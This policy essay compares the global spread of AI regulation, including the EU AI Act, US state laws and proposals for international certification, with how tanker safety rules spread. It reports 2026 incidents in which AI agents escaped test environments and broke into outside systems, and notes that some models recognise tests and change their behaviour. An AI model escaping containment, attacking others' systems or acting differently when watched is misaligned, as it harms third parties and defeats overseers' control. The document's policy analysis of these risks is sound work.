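Companies outside Europe are paying attention to the AI Act. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports that the Thomson Reuters Foundation sampled almost 3,000 companies and found that nearly half of those citing the act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. But a company may cite the act because it sees a legal risk in one market, and the count does not measure how many companies changed what they do in other markets.

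The better evidence of a de facto effect concerns the developers. Greenleaf cites Anthropic as an example of a company extending an EU rule to its operations worldwide. The American companies that signed the Code's safety chapter committed to testing and reporting on models they sell everywhere. Christoph argues that compliance teams can either write a package of evidence for Europe alone or write one that regulators in other countries can also use. If a shared package is cheaper than a separate one for each country, companies will choose it whether or not those countries copy the law. He expects this to work best in countries that import AI, since countries with their own AI industries may prefer their own tests.

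The EU's share of the credit is unclear, because several of these developers published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and California drew on the same practice. If a company would have tested its models anyway, the European rule changed its paperwork more than its conduct. The rule still matters if the company later wants to stop testing, because it could change a voluntary policy in a day but would still be bound by Article 55.

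Governments have copied the AI Act less than they copied the GDPR. Greenleaf cites Chile as an example of a legislature following the AI Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also sets duties for high-impact uses and for models above a computing threshold, and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Its maximum fine is about $20,000, so developers have little to fear from it. The American states took the ideas of a computing threshold and incident reports from the AI Act, but their wording follows California's.

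Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecasts in August 2022, before ChatGPT and two years before the AI Act became law. The Commission's proposal did not yet include rules for general-purpose models. They thought a de facto effect was likely for some of these models if the final act covered them and compliance required changes early in development. The act does cover them, and the companies' conduct is consistent with the forecast but does not prove it.

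They were also right that the US federal government was unlikely to copy the EU's law, and that the states, above all California, were more promising. They suggested that a "California effect" might follow, in which state rules lead companies to lobby for a federal one. Companies are now lobbying for one national standard, but many want it in order to escape the state laws, a motive the original prediction did not emphasise. Matt Schruers, who heads the tech industry's Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked on the panel that Keith describes whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach or not". In May, his association had asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but the governor signed it.

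It is too early to test the forecast on what they considered the strongest case, "high-risk" systems such as medical devices and software for managing workers, because the EU has delayed most of the duties for these systems until December 2027 or later. They also warned that it is hard to tell whether a country is copying the EU or responding to the same need. The tanker record has the same problem.

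### Whether the incidents of 2026 worked like a spill

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Advocates of regulation treated these events much as senators had treated the Exxon Valdez. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column published days after OpenAI's disclosure, presents the FRONTIER Act as an answer to the incident.

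Obernolte and Trahan introduced that bill on 23 July, the same week as the news, but they had published its main provisions on 4 June, so the incidents did not produce it. The incidents may have influenced Trahan's November version, which would require wider incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But by then the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, which gave her another reason to rewrite the bill. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, though the question did not separate safety from complaints about electricity and land.

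The state frontier laws don't show a spill effect either. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, before the incidents. Illinois's legislature normally finishes its session at the end of May, so SB 315 very probably predates them too. California enacted more AI laws in September 2026, but its legislators have to introduce most bills by February, though they can rewrite them later in the year.

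Five months is a short time to judge, since Congress took more than a year to respond to the Exxon Valdez. The Commission reacted to the Erika much faster, but it has not proposed a new law this time, partly because it already had one. The newest part of the AI Act to take effect, on 2 December 2026, is unrelated to the incidents. It bans systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

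Enforcement followed in Europe. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about testing and monitoring, then asked on 6 November how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. People can see oil on a beach, but an AI incident can create public pressure only if someone detects and discloses it.

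Both companies had answered by 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Officially, it has only requested information. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several European groups and researchers urge EU leaders to go as far as fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also ask EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

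The case may depend on whether the act covers a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers say it applies only once a model is on the market. A Commission official answered that the EU will not apply the rules during tests, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as it did with Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Article 55 also supports the Commission, because it requires developers to assess the risks of developing a model as well as of selling it. The companies could reply that these duties do not apply to a model nobody has sold yet.

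If the Commission brings a case and loses on this point, European lawmakers would have to amend the act to cover models in testing. The incidents of 2026 would then have led to a new rule, much as the sinking of the Erika did.

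## The case that AI developers can escape one jurisdiction's rules

The doubt over whether the AI Act covers models in testing is part of a wider problem with the tanker comparison. An owner who wants to deliver oil to Rotterdam has to bring the tanker there, but an AI developer can keep its most capable model inside the company, sell it everywhere except Europe, or sell Europeans a different version. Officials also learn less from examining a model than port inspectors learn from examining a hull. Few governments have copied the AI Act so far, and the Trump administration opposes strict AI rules both abroad and in the American states.

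### Models that never reach the market

AI can cause harm before a company sells it. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies should not count on the AI Act exempting such models.

Both sides can cite the text of the EU AI Act. It applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. Recital 97, in the preamble, says the duties for models should not apply to a model that a company uses for purely internal processes.

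But the recital sets two conditions. The internal use must not be essential to a product or service the company provides to others, and it must not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write the software it sells, or to train its next product, may struggle to meet the first condition. A model that breaks into another company's servers may fail the second. Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but that exception helps the Commission less. The act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

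California's SB 53 is clearer. It covers a company from the moment it starts training a frontier model. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using a model internally, including the risk that it evades oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of these risks, every three months by default. The law's definition of a reportable incident is narrower. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So a developer might not have to report an escape that hurts nobody, like the one in July. New York's act follows California's on most points.

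The author's own rough comparison is with the Prestige. Spain could not set a hull standard for the ship because it was only sailing past the coast, not calling at a Spanish port. If a model in a Californian test environment breaks into computers in Paris, the EU is in a similar position, because the model was never offered on its market.

The EU is still better placed than Spain was. No treaty gives AI models a right of innocent passage, so European lawmakers could extend the act to cover models in testing. The developer of an unreleased model also usually sells other models in Europe, so it could lose that business if it ignored a wider law. The comparison also suggests that California and Congress could close the gap most easily, because they can regulate how American developers train and test models, much as a flag state regulates its own ships.

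### Releases that skip Europe

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, has the best figures on how often developers hold models back. Its *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delayed or withheld releases across the two markets to regulation, though the study has not gone through formal peer review.

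The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays. However, the act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months the data covers, and nobody could enforce them yet.

TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta launched its chatbots in the EU 18 months later than in the United States, and released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was still unavailable in the EU and the UK weeks after its launch elsewhere. Google postponed its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington.

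The clearest recent case is Apple's new assistant, Siri AI. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that in this case requires Apple to give rival assistants similar access to its devices. Apple offered to provide that access through an intermediary, phased in over 18 months, and says the European Commission refused. According to BuzzArena's *iOS 27.3*, the Commission says that the law does not forbid the launch and that Apple has not proposed a compliant solution. The German article *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* reports that in November Siri AI was still unavailable on European iPhones and iPads, though Europeans could use it on their Macs.

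As critics of the Brussels effect would expect, Apple left a feature out in one region rather than open its phones to rivals worldwide and sell one version. Leaving out a software feature costs little, so $D$, the cost of keeping two versions in Siegmann and Anderljung's inequality, was small. Apple evidently thought the compliant version would cost it more.

Companies rarely publish what a delay costs them, but a rough upper limit is easy to work out. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU at 15 to 22 per cent of the world AI market. GovAI found that the web version of Claude 3 Opus, which ranked as the most capable model at the time, reached the EU 71 days late. If a developer lost all its European sales of a model for that long, the loss would be

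$$0.15 \times \frac{71}{365} \approx 2.9\%$$

of a year's worldwide sales, or 4.3 per cent using the higher share. That is close to the AI Act's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover. Anthropic's real loss was smaller, because European developers could build on the model from the first day. A company that left Europe for good would lose the full 15 to 22 per cent every year, which helps explain why companies delay releases there but seldom abandon the market.

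Many European policymakers suspect that companies delay releases to make a political point, according to CEPA, while the companies say they are being cautious. GovAI's data don't settle which is true, but they show that the companies withheld or delayed fewer models over time and held back no publicly released model in the first five months of 2026. GovAI's explanations for the decline include better compliance departments and clearer guidance from regulators. John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, still wants policymakers to weigh the risk of delay when they design AI rules, according to *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026).

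Some limits on AI products in Europe don't come from European law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra without an EU data zone, an option to keep customers' data on servers in Europe. GovAI attributes nine cases in its data to causes such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages.

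Developers can vary a model's safeguards without retraining it, which matters more for safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer some models, such as GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. The filters that block dangerous requests are separate from the model, so a developer could make them strict for Europeans and loose for everyone else. Tests and security are harder to vary by region, but if a test done for EU regulators reveals a problem, the act does not oblige the developer to fix it for customers elsewhere.

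Withholding a model also protects Europe less than barring a tanker did. A tanker that Europe turned away took most of its risk to another coast. If a developer keeps a model out of Europe to avoid the act, people in Europe can't easily misuse it, but someone in another country can still use it to attack a European hospital's computers.

Publishing a model's weights has a similar effect, because anyone can then copy them. An open licence does not exempt a developer from the duties for models with systemic risk, as Arab48 explains, but no regulator can recall every copy.

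### What an inspector can check

A tanker's papers show what kind of hull it has, but a regulator has to test an AI model to learn what it can do. The other checks available to the regulator mostly concern the developer. It can easily check whether the developer has published a safety framework, filed its reports and met its deadlines. It can also compare the developer's claims about computing power with the developer's records, and send experts to test how well the company guards the model's weights.

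A clean test result proves less than it seems to. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability $p$ each time someone tries to obtain one. The chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so after 3,000 clean attempts a regulator can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about one in a thousand. If users then make a million similar attempts, up to a thousand could succeed. The calculation also assumes that the attackers use the same methods as the testers, and that the model behaves normally in tests. Researchers have found that some models recognise a test and change their behaviour.

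Regulators have also had trouble getting access to models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that before the AI Office's powers took effect, OpenAI had let the Commission examine a new model, but talks with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos. IAPP also cited a Politico report that officials in the office thought it was understaffed. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes a voluntary arrangement in September that gave the agency both models. The arrangement took five months and followed pressure from the European Parliament. The Commission has not said whether that pressure produced the agreement.

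Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to AI models under Article 92 of the AI Act, through their programming interface or source code. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says the Commission could evaluate models before release, while *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) says Europe has no pre-release check. Constantin's point matters more for developers, because they don't need the Commission's approval to launch a model. The American review of Astra was voluntary and did not amount to approval either. Shipping rules are stricter, because a tanker needs certificates before it can trade.

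AI safety also has no agreed fix like the double hull. A second hull works even if the crew makes mistakes, and researchers used later accident data to estimate that double hulls reduced tanker spills by 62 per cent. AI developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, monitor agents and isolate test environments. All of these help, but none is reliable alone, and nobody has a comparable estimate of their effect. AI laws therefore mostly require developers to follow a procedure and document it.

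Shipping also has rules like that. Since 1998 the IMO's International Safety Management Code has required tanker companies to run a documented safety system and submit it to audits. Governments can therefore agree on procedures worldwide without agreeing on one design. But procedures depend on honest and careful auditors, and the inadequate surveys of the Erika show that a certificate can be unreliable.

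When Congress required double hulls in 1990, there was no agreement that they were the right fix either, but shipyards could at least build them. A government that wanted to regulate frontier AI in the same way would have to decide what to require.

### Why few governments have copied the act

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Alex Engler doubted that it would become a world standard. He forecast its influence provision by provision in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. The start dates in this table come from Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* and from *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026) by Report, an Azerbaijani news agency.

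| Type of AI | Engler's forecast | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | Strong worldwide effect, but foreign companies, governments and standards bodies would help to shape the rules | August 2028 |
| AI for hiring, credit and education | Strong on international platforms, weak for local software | December 2027 |
| Chatbots that must identify themselves as AI | Nearly universal on websites, less so in apps | August 2026 |

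His reasons resemble Siegmann and Anderljung's. Factories save money by making every unit the same way, so a manufacturer will probably apply the European rules to its whole production line. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from users in every country, so Microsoft, its owner, would find it hard to separate a European version from the rest. But a company that builds a separate hiring model for each employer can follow the act for its European clients and ignore it for the others.

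Engler did not consider general-purpose models. They resemble LinkedIn more than the hiring software, because one model serves every country. His reasoning therefore suggests a wider effect for them than he concluded. Most of his forecast is also untested, because only the chatbot duty has started, and he expected it to matter least.

Apparently in 2025, Anda Bologa of CEPA looked for countries that had followed the act and found few. Peru had two AI laws on the European pattern, and Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. Norway was adopting the act itself because of its close ties to the EU. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan had all chosen lighter rules. Even this count was too high, because the Canadian bill had already died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

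Bologa's explanations include the act's complexity and the cost of complying before launch. She overstates the cost, because most providers of high-risk systems are allowed to assess themselves without paying an outside auditor. She also thought a scandal could make the European model more attractive. The incidents of 2026 were such a scandal, but few legislatures could have written a new law in the months since.

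The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu worry that countries that copied the act would also copy its weaknesses. They argue that the EU built it on product safety law, which treats risk as the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. That works for an exploding battery but less well for discrimination or surveillance, where many small harms can add up and are hard to measure. The act also leaves companies and private standards bodies to turn broad principles into technical rules. If Almada and Radu are right, the act could spread widely and still protect people poorly, and the EU could then find it harder to correct the weaknesses through a treaty.

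This objection is weaker for frontier models, because the main worries there are attacks, weapons and loss of control, which fit a safety law better than discrimination does. But the frontier duties also rely heavily on companies to define and assess their own risks.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI providers' privacy policies still used the vocabulary of the GDPR, while the AI Act had left "only faint traces". Mistral, a French company, was the only provider to mention the act. But privacy policies are unlikely to cover the act's duties on testing and security, and the study came out nine months before the Commission could enforce those duties.

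More recent documents show the act having some effect. OpenAI has published the training data summary that the act requires for GPT-6 Astra, and in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) the company says it has strengthened its approach to safety and security in line with the EU's framework. But that statement is also advertising, addressed to Europeans two days before enforcement began, and it doesn't show how much the company would have done anyway.

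In the United States, too, the AI bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the strictest bills failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports this pattern in its comparison of state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026. OPA 90, by contrast, required a hull that hardly any tanker had.

However, the spread of double-hull rules did not depend much on countries copying US law. Canada drew on OPA 90 for its own standards, but most countries adopted double-hull requirements through the IMO. The small number of countries imitating the AI Act is therefore weaker evidence against the tanker method than against the Brussels effect.

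### Governments that push back

The EU has weakened its example by postponing parts of the act. In July 2026 its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Andres Ojaver, an Estonian legal consultant, told a conference in Baku that the technical standards and supporting infrastructure were not ready, according to Report. Governments looking to Europe for a working example will have to wait. But the Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models, so the rules that matter most for frontier AI are now in force.

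Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to its public to keep the output consistent with "core socialist values", and those that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. No company would apply the values requirement worldwide, so any company selling in both China and Europe already has to vary its product. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reports that Siri AI is missing from China, as well as from European phones, while Apple works through the Chinese requirements. The Chinese rules do not cover companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover internal use either.

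Chinese developers still have to meet European rules when they sell in Europe. In August, the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48.

American opposition is the most serious obstacle, because most of the leading developers are American. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose digital rules burden American companies, and that August he also threatened to limit chip exports. At home, his administration has used lawsuits and funding conditions against state AI laws. If Congress overrode the state frontier laws without replacing them, developers would face binding frontier rules in Europe but none in the United States.

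The US government can also control what Europeans can buy. GovAI reports that American export controls led Anthropic to pull its widely available Fable model and the restricted Mythos, and suggests that American security concerns may now be a bigger barrier to European access than European regulation. The closest equivalent in shipping is a flag state's power to withdraw a ship's certificates wherever the ship is.

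Unlike the carbon charge on shipping, the AI Act is already law and does not need other governments' votes, so Washington would have to persuade the EU itself to back down. The EU backed down over airline emissions in 2012, but in November 2026 the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the July incidents.

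## Whether any international body could adopt a national AI rule

Most countries got their double-hull rules through the IMO, which already existed when the Exxon Valdez ran aground and could amend a binding treaty that covered nearly all the world's merchant shipping. A government that wants its AI rule to spread the same way has no such body. The table lists the nearest candidates as of early December 2026.

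| Body | Who takes part | Does its output bind? | Pace | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National standards bodies, with experts from companies and universities | Only where a law or contract refers to it | About three years for a standard | General management of AI, no danger thresholds |
| European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies of European countries | Optional, but following an approved standard creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act | Too slow for the act's original dates | No, mainly high-risk uses such as hiring |
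| G7 code of conduct, with OECD reporting | Seven governments and the EU; companies file the reports | No | Code in 2023, reporting from 2025, revision in May 2026 | Yes, in general terms |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024 | No | Tests within weeks, no set process for making rules | Yes, most directly |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all 193 member states | No | One report and one meeting a year | Yes, as evidence without recommendations |
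| US-China dialogue | Two governments | No | Agreed in May 2026, incident channel added in September | Yes, incidents and testing |

None of these bodies can require a government to change its law. A Council of Europe convention on AI, which governments began signing in September 2024, binds the countries that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no tests for frontier models.

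### The standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had published more than 24,500 standards by 2023, according to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). ISO runs its AI committee jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses, much as the International Safety Management Code does for shipping companies. It does not define which abilities make a model too dangerous to release.

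ISO standards are voluntary, but trade law gives them some force. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade relies heavily on international standards because governments are tempted to write technical rules that favour their own producers. A government that bases a rule on an international standard is safer from a legal challenge. But the agreement does not require governments to regulate, so a country without an AI law could ignore the standard.

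CEN and CENELEC, Europe's standards bodies, write the detailed standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems. They had approved the first by the summer of 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The frontier rules instead go through the Code of Practice that the Commission's AI Office organised. CEN and CENELEC could help bring the high-risk rules to ISO, but they have no frontier standard to propose.

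### The forums

The G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects companies' reports on how they follow it. In May 2026, officials updated the reporting framework and encouraged wider use of the OECD's categories for AI incidents. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from the G7 summit at Évian a month later did not mention the process. In 2024, the Australian Institute of International Affairs observed that such forums mostly produce declarations of intent, which still seems right.

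The AI safety institutes have the technical skill the others lack, because their staff test frontier models. The American institute has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But in June 2026 President Trump created a separate voluntary scheme for early access, led by the Treasury and two security agencies. His order gave the institute's parent agency only a consultative role and expressly ruled out mandatory licences.

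*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that could write standards together. The signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, mostly American allies, could act quickly and have the expertise, but other countries would see little legitimacy in their rules. This group suits setting safety thresholds, which requires members to have similar attitudes to risk. Adding China would make the work slower but more legitimate, which suits plans for responding to incidents. A group open to every country would have the most legitimacy but the least speed and expertise.

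The UN has tried a forum open to all countries, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. A scientific panel co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa presented its first report there. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

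According to the panel's report, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. A rule that both countries adopted would cover about nine tenths of that capacity without any other country's vote. But if an AI treaty copied MARPOL's tonnage test, with computing power in place of tonnage, the United States could block any amendment by itself.

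The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an AI dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they added a channel for reporting incidents. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, and that a summit in Shenzhen later that month would advance the dialogue (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026).

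Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to produce comprehensive rules. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, thought the September agreement might be close to the most the US-China relationship could support. China says it wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

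China has meanwhile started its own organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July. No Western country was among them, and participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought it offered few clear commitments. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* that Beijing uses such bodies to promote a model of digital governance unconstrained by human rights law.

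### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an approach that would not need a treaty. A group of governments would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries, and members would limit trade with countries that fail certification.

The organisation would first agree on minimum standards with national regulators. Under one proposal, each country would require licences for models trained with more than, for example, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Developers would tell the regulator about their data and hardware before training, and data centres would have to turn away unlicensed projects.

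The two example thresholds fit together. If each chip performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a data centre with 1,000 chips reaches the licensing threshold in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1{,}000 \times 5 \times 10^{14}} = 2 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 23 days. Reaching California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would take the same centre more than six years. A developer could split a training run among smaller centres to stay under the limit, so Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators also consider how close together and how well connected the centres are.

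The organisation would then audit each country to check whether it had written the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. A country without the staff to inspect developers could ask the organisation to do it, but the country would still impose any penalties.

Finally, members would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting chips to those countries. The organisation could make enforcing these bans a condition of certification. Governments normally hope others will bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker, but a government that stopped enforcing these bans would then risk its own certificate.

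Trager and colleagues took these parts from existing regimes:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each country supervises its airlines. The United States then runs its own assessments against ICAO standards and can keep out airlines from countries that fail. FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* shows that the American rating applies to the country's aviation authority, so a careful airline can suffer for its government's weak supervision.
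- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up against money laundering, has no treaty. It reviews whether countries' laws work in practice and publishes lists of those with weak controls. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 to 76 per cent, though it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell.
- The IMO audits its member states, and ports can detain or refuse ships from countries that fall short.

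The IMO comparison is weaker than it looks because the tanker rules depended on the committee's power to bind governments by vote, and the AI proposal has no equivalent. Under the proposal, a country could ignore the standards if it accepted the loss of trade. The IMO's present audits played no role in adopting the tanker rules, since their framework dates from December 2013, ten years after the last single-hull amendments.

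### Objections to certification

Inspectors could leak trade secrets. States with less advanced AI industries might use the organisation to learn how the leading models work, much as some states are believed to have learned about nuclear technology through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Trager and colleagues reply that national regulators would inspect their own companies, and that the organisation would see little beyond each country's enforcement record. But writing good standards may require secret knowledge. If a new algorithm cuts the computation needed for training tenfold, a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations becomes far too high, and the country that knows this may not want to say so. Trager and colleagues admit that confidentiality procedures would only partly solve the problem.

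The great powers' interests also diverge more in AI than they did in aviation or nuclear safeguards. The proposal would reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, or start with a group of allies and expand later. Starting small makes agreement easier, but countries outside the group may see the standards as a way to serve the founders' interests.

The condition that makes every member enforce the bans also makes the regime fragile. Trager and colleagues accept that if a key market left, others might follow, leaving a weaker regime or none. The United States is the obvious candidate to leave, but it would probably not qualify for certification anyway, because the sketched standards depend on mandatory licences and Trump's order rules them out. The EU might not qualify either, since developers do not need the Commission's approval to train or launch a model.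 The founders could choose a lower standard, such as incident reporting, but a certificate would then prove less.

An import ban would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified model wrote part of a program, whereas a port official can see a tanker. Like tanker rules, money laundering rules are easier to enforce, because most money passes through banks that governments can supervise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that cloud companies could fill the banks' role by identifying their customers, but that a company running its own chips uses no such intermediary. This weakness matters less for the most advanced models as long as a handful of known companies build them.

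Trade law looks like a smaller problem. Trager and colleagues think the bans would fit within the exceptions for safety and national security, provided they did not discriminate arbitrarily. The exceptions are less certain to cover a ban based on how a product was made rather than on what it contains. Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions "arguably" cover such a ban.

The proposal has had little practical effect. The hope was that a global summit would set milestones, with agreement on the structure within six months. Britain hosted the summit in November 2023, but governments did not agree to build such an organisation there or at later summits.

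The idea still appears in other proposals. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), whose lead author, Lewis Ho, also worked on the certification proposal, cites the IMO, ICAO and FATF as bodies that monitor whether countries adopt good regulation, and mentions inspections of large data centres as a more intrusive option. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) favours certifying the AI systems themselves. Accredited private auditors would check them against shared standards, and governments would accept each other's certificates. That would spare companies duplicate tests, but it would put no pressure on governments without AI laws to pass them.

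### Learning from each other's rules

The political scientist Ben Crum doubts that the EU will export finished rules. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) replaces the Brussels effect with experimentalist governance, a theory that Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed. The theory describes governments that share a problem and broad goals but do not know which measures work. Each tries its own approach, watches the others and copies what seems useful. Their rules may converge over time, or stay different because the countries are different.

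Crum's main evidence is the text of the AI Act. The act has a few firm rules, such as its list of banned uses, but it mostly sets out procedures and leaves standards bodies, companies and the AI Office to work out the details. It also contains two competing strategies. National authorities supervise most high-risk applications, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and nobody yet knows which will do more to reduce harm. Crum thinks other governments are unlikely to copy such an unsettled law whole and expects the EU to revise it partly in response to what those governments try.

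Some developments since then support him. The EU postponed its high-risk rules when the standards were not ready. Officials in California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that risk categories from the international scientific reports now appear in Chinese law. Crum also expected enforcement to involve repeated exchanges with companies, not quick fines, unless there was a sudden crisis. Even after the incidents of July 2026, the Commission spent months sending questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

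His argument about the market is less convincing for frontier AI. He expects AI applications to be easy to vary between countries, because customers can switch models and intermediaries adapt them to local needs. That is true of a hiring tool, but less true of how frontier models are trained and tested.

The theory also does not explain how rules reach governments that do not want to learn. Tanker rules did go through trial and revision, as the IMO changed its phase-out dates in 2001 and again in 2003. But the revised dates bound shipowners even in countries that had resisted them, unless their governments opted out. Without a similar way to bind AI developers, a developer can profit from the most permissive country's rules while other countries learn from each other.

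### A route without a treaty

Incident reporting probably has the best chance of spreading. Governments can require it without agreeing on which models are dangerous or which safeguards work. The EU and California already require it, and the OECD's categories could give them common terms. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each have to require major companies at home to report serious incidents before the two governments' warning channel could work. A national rule would then be the basis for an international arrangement. Standards bodies could later write the shared definitions into a voluntary standard, which other governments could adopt in their laws or purchasing contracts.

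The plan has gaps even in this easy case. Congress has not passed a reporting law, so Washington would depend on voluntary reports and on what California collects. Triolo thinks one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, but California's definition may not cover such a break-in if nobody gets hurt. He also thinks the channel will last only if both governments trust it with sensitive information.

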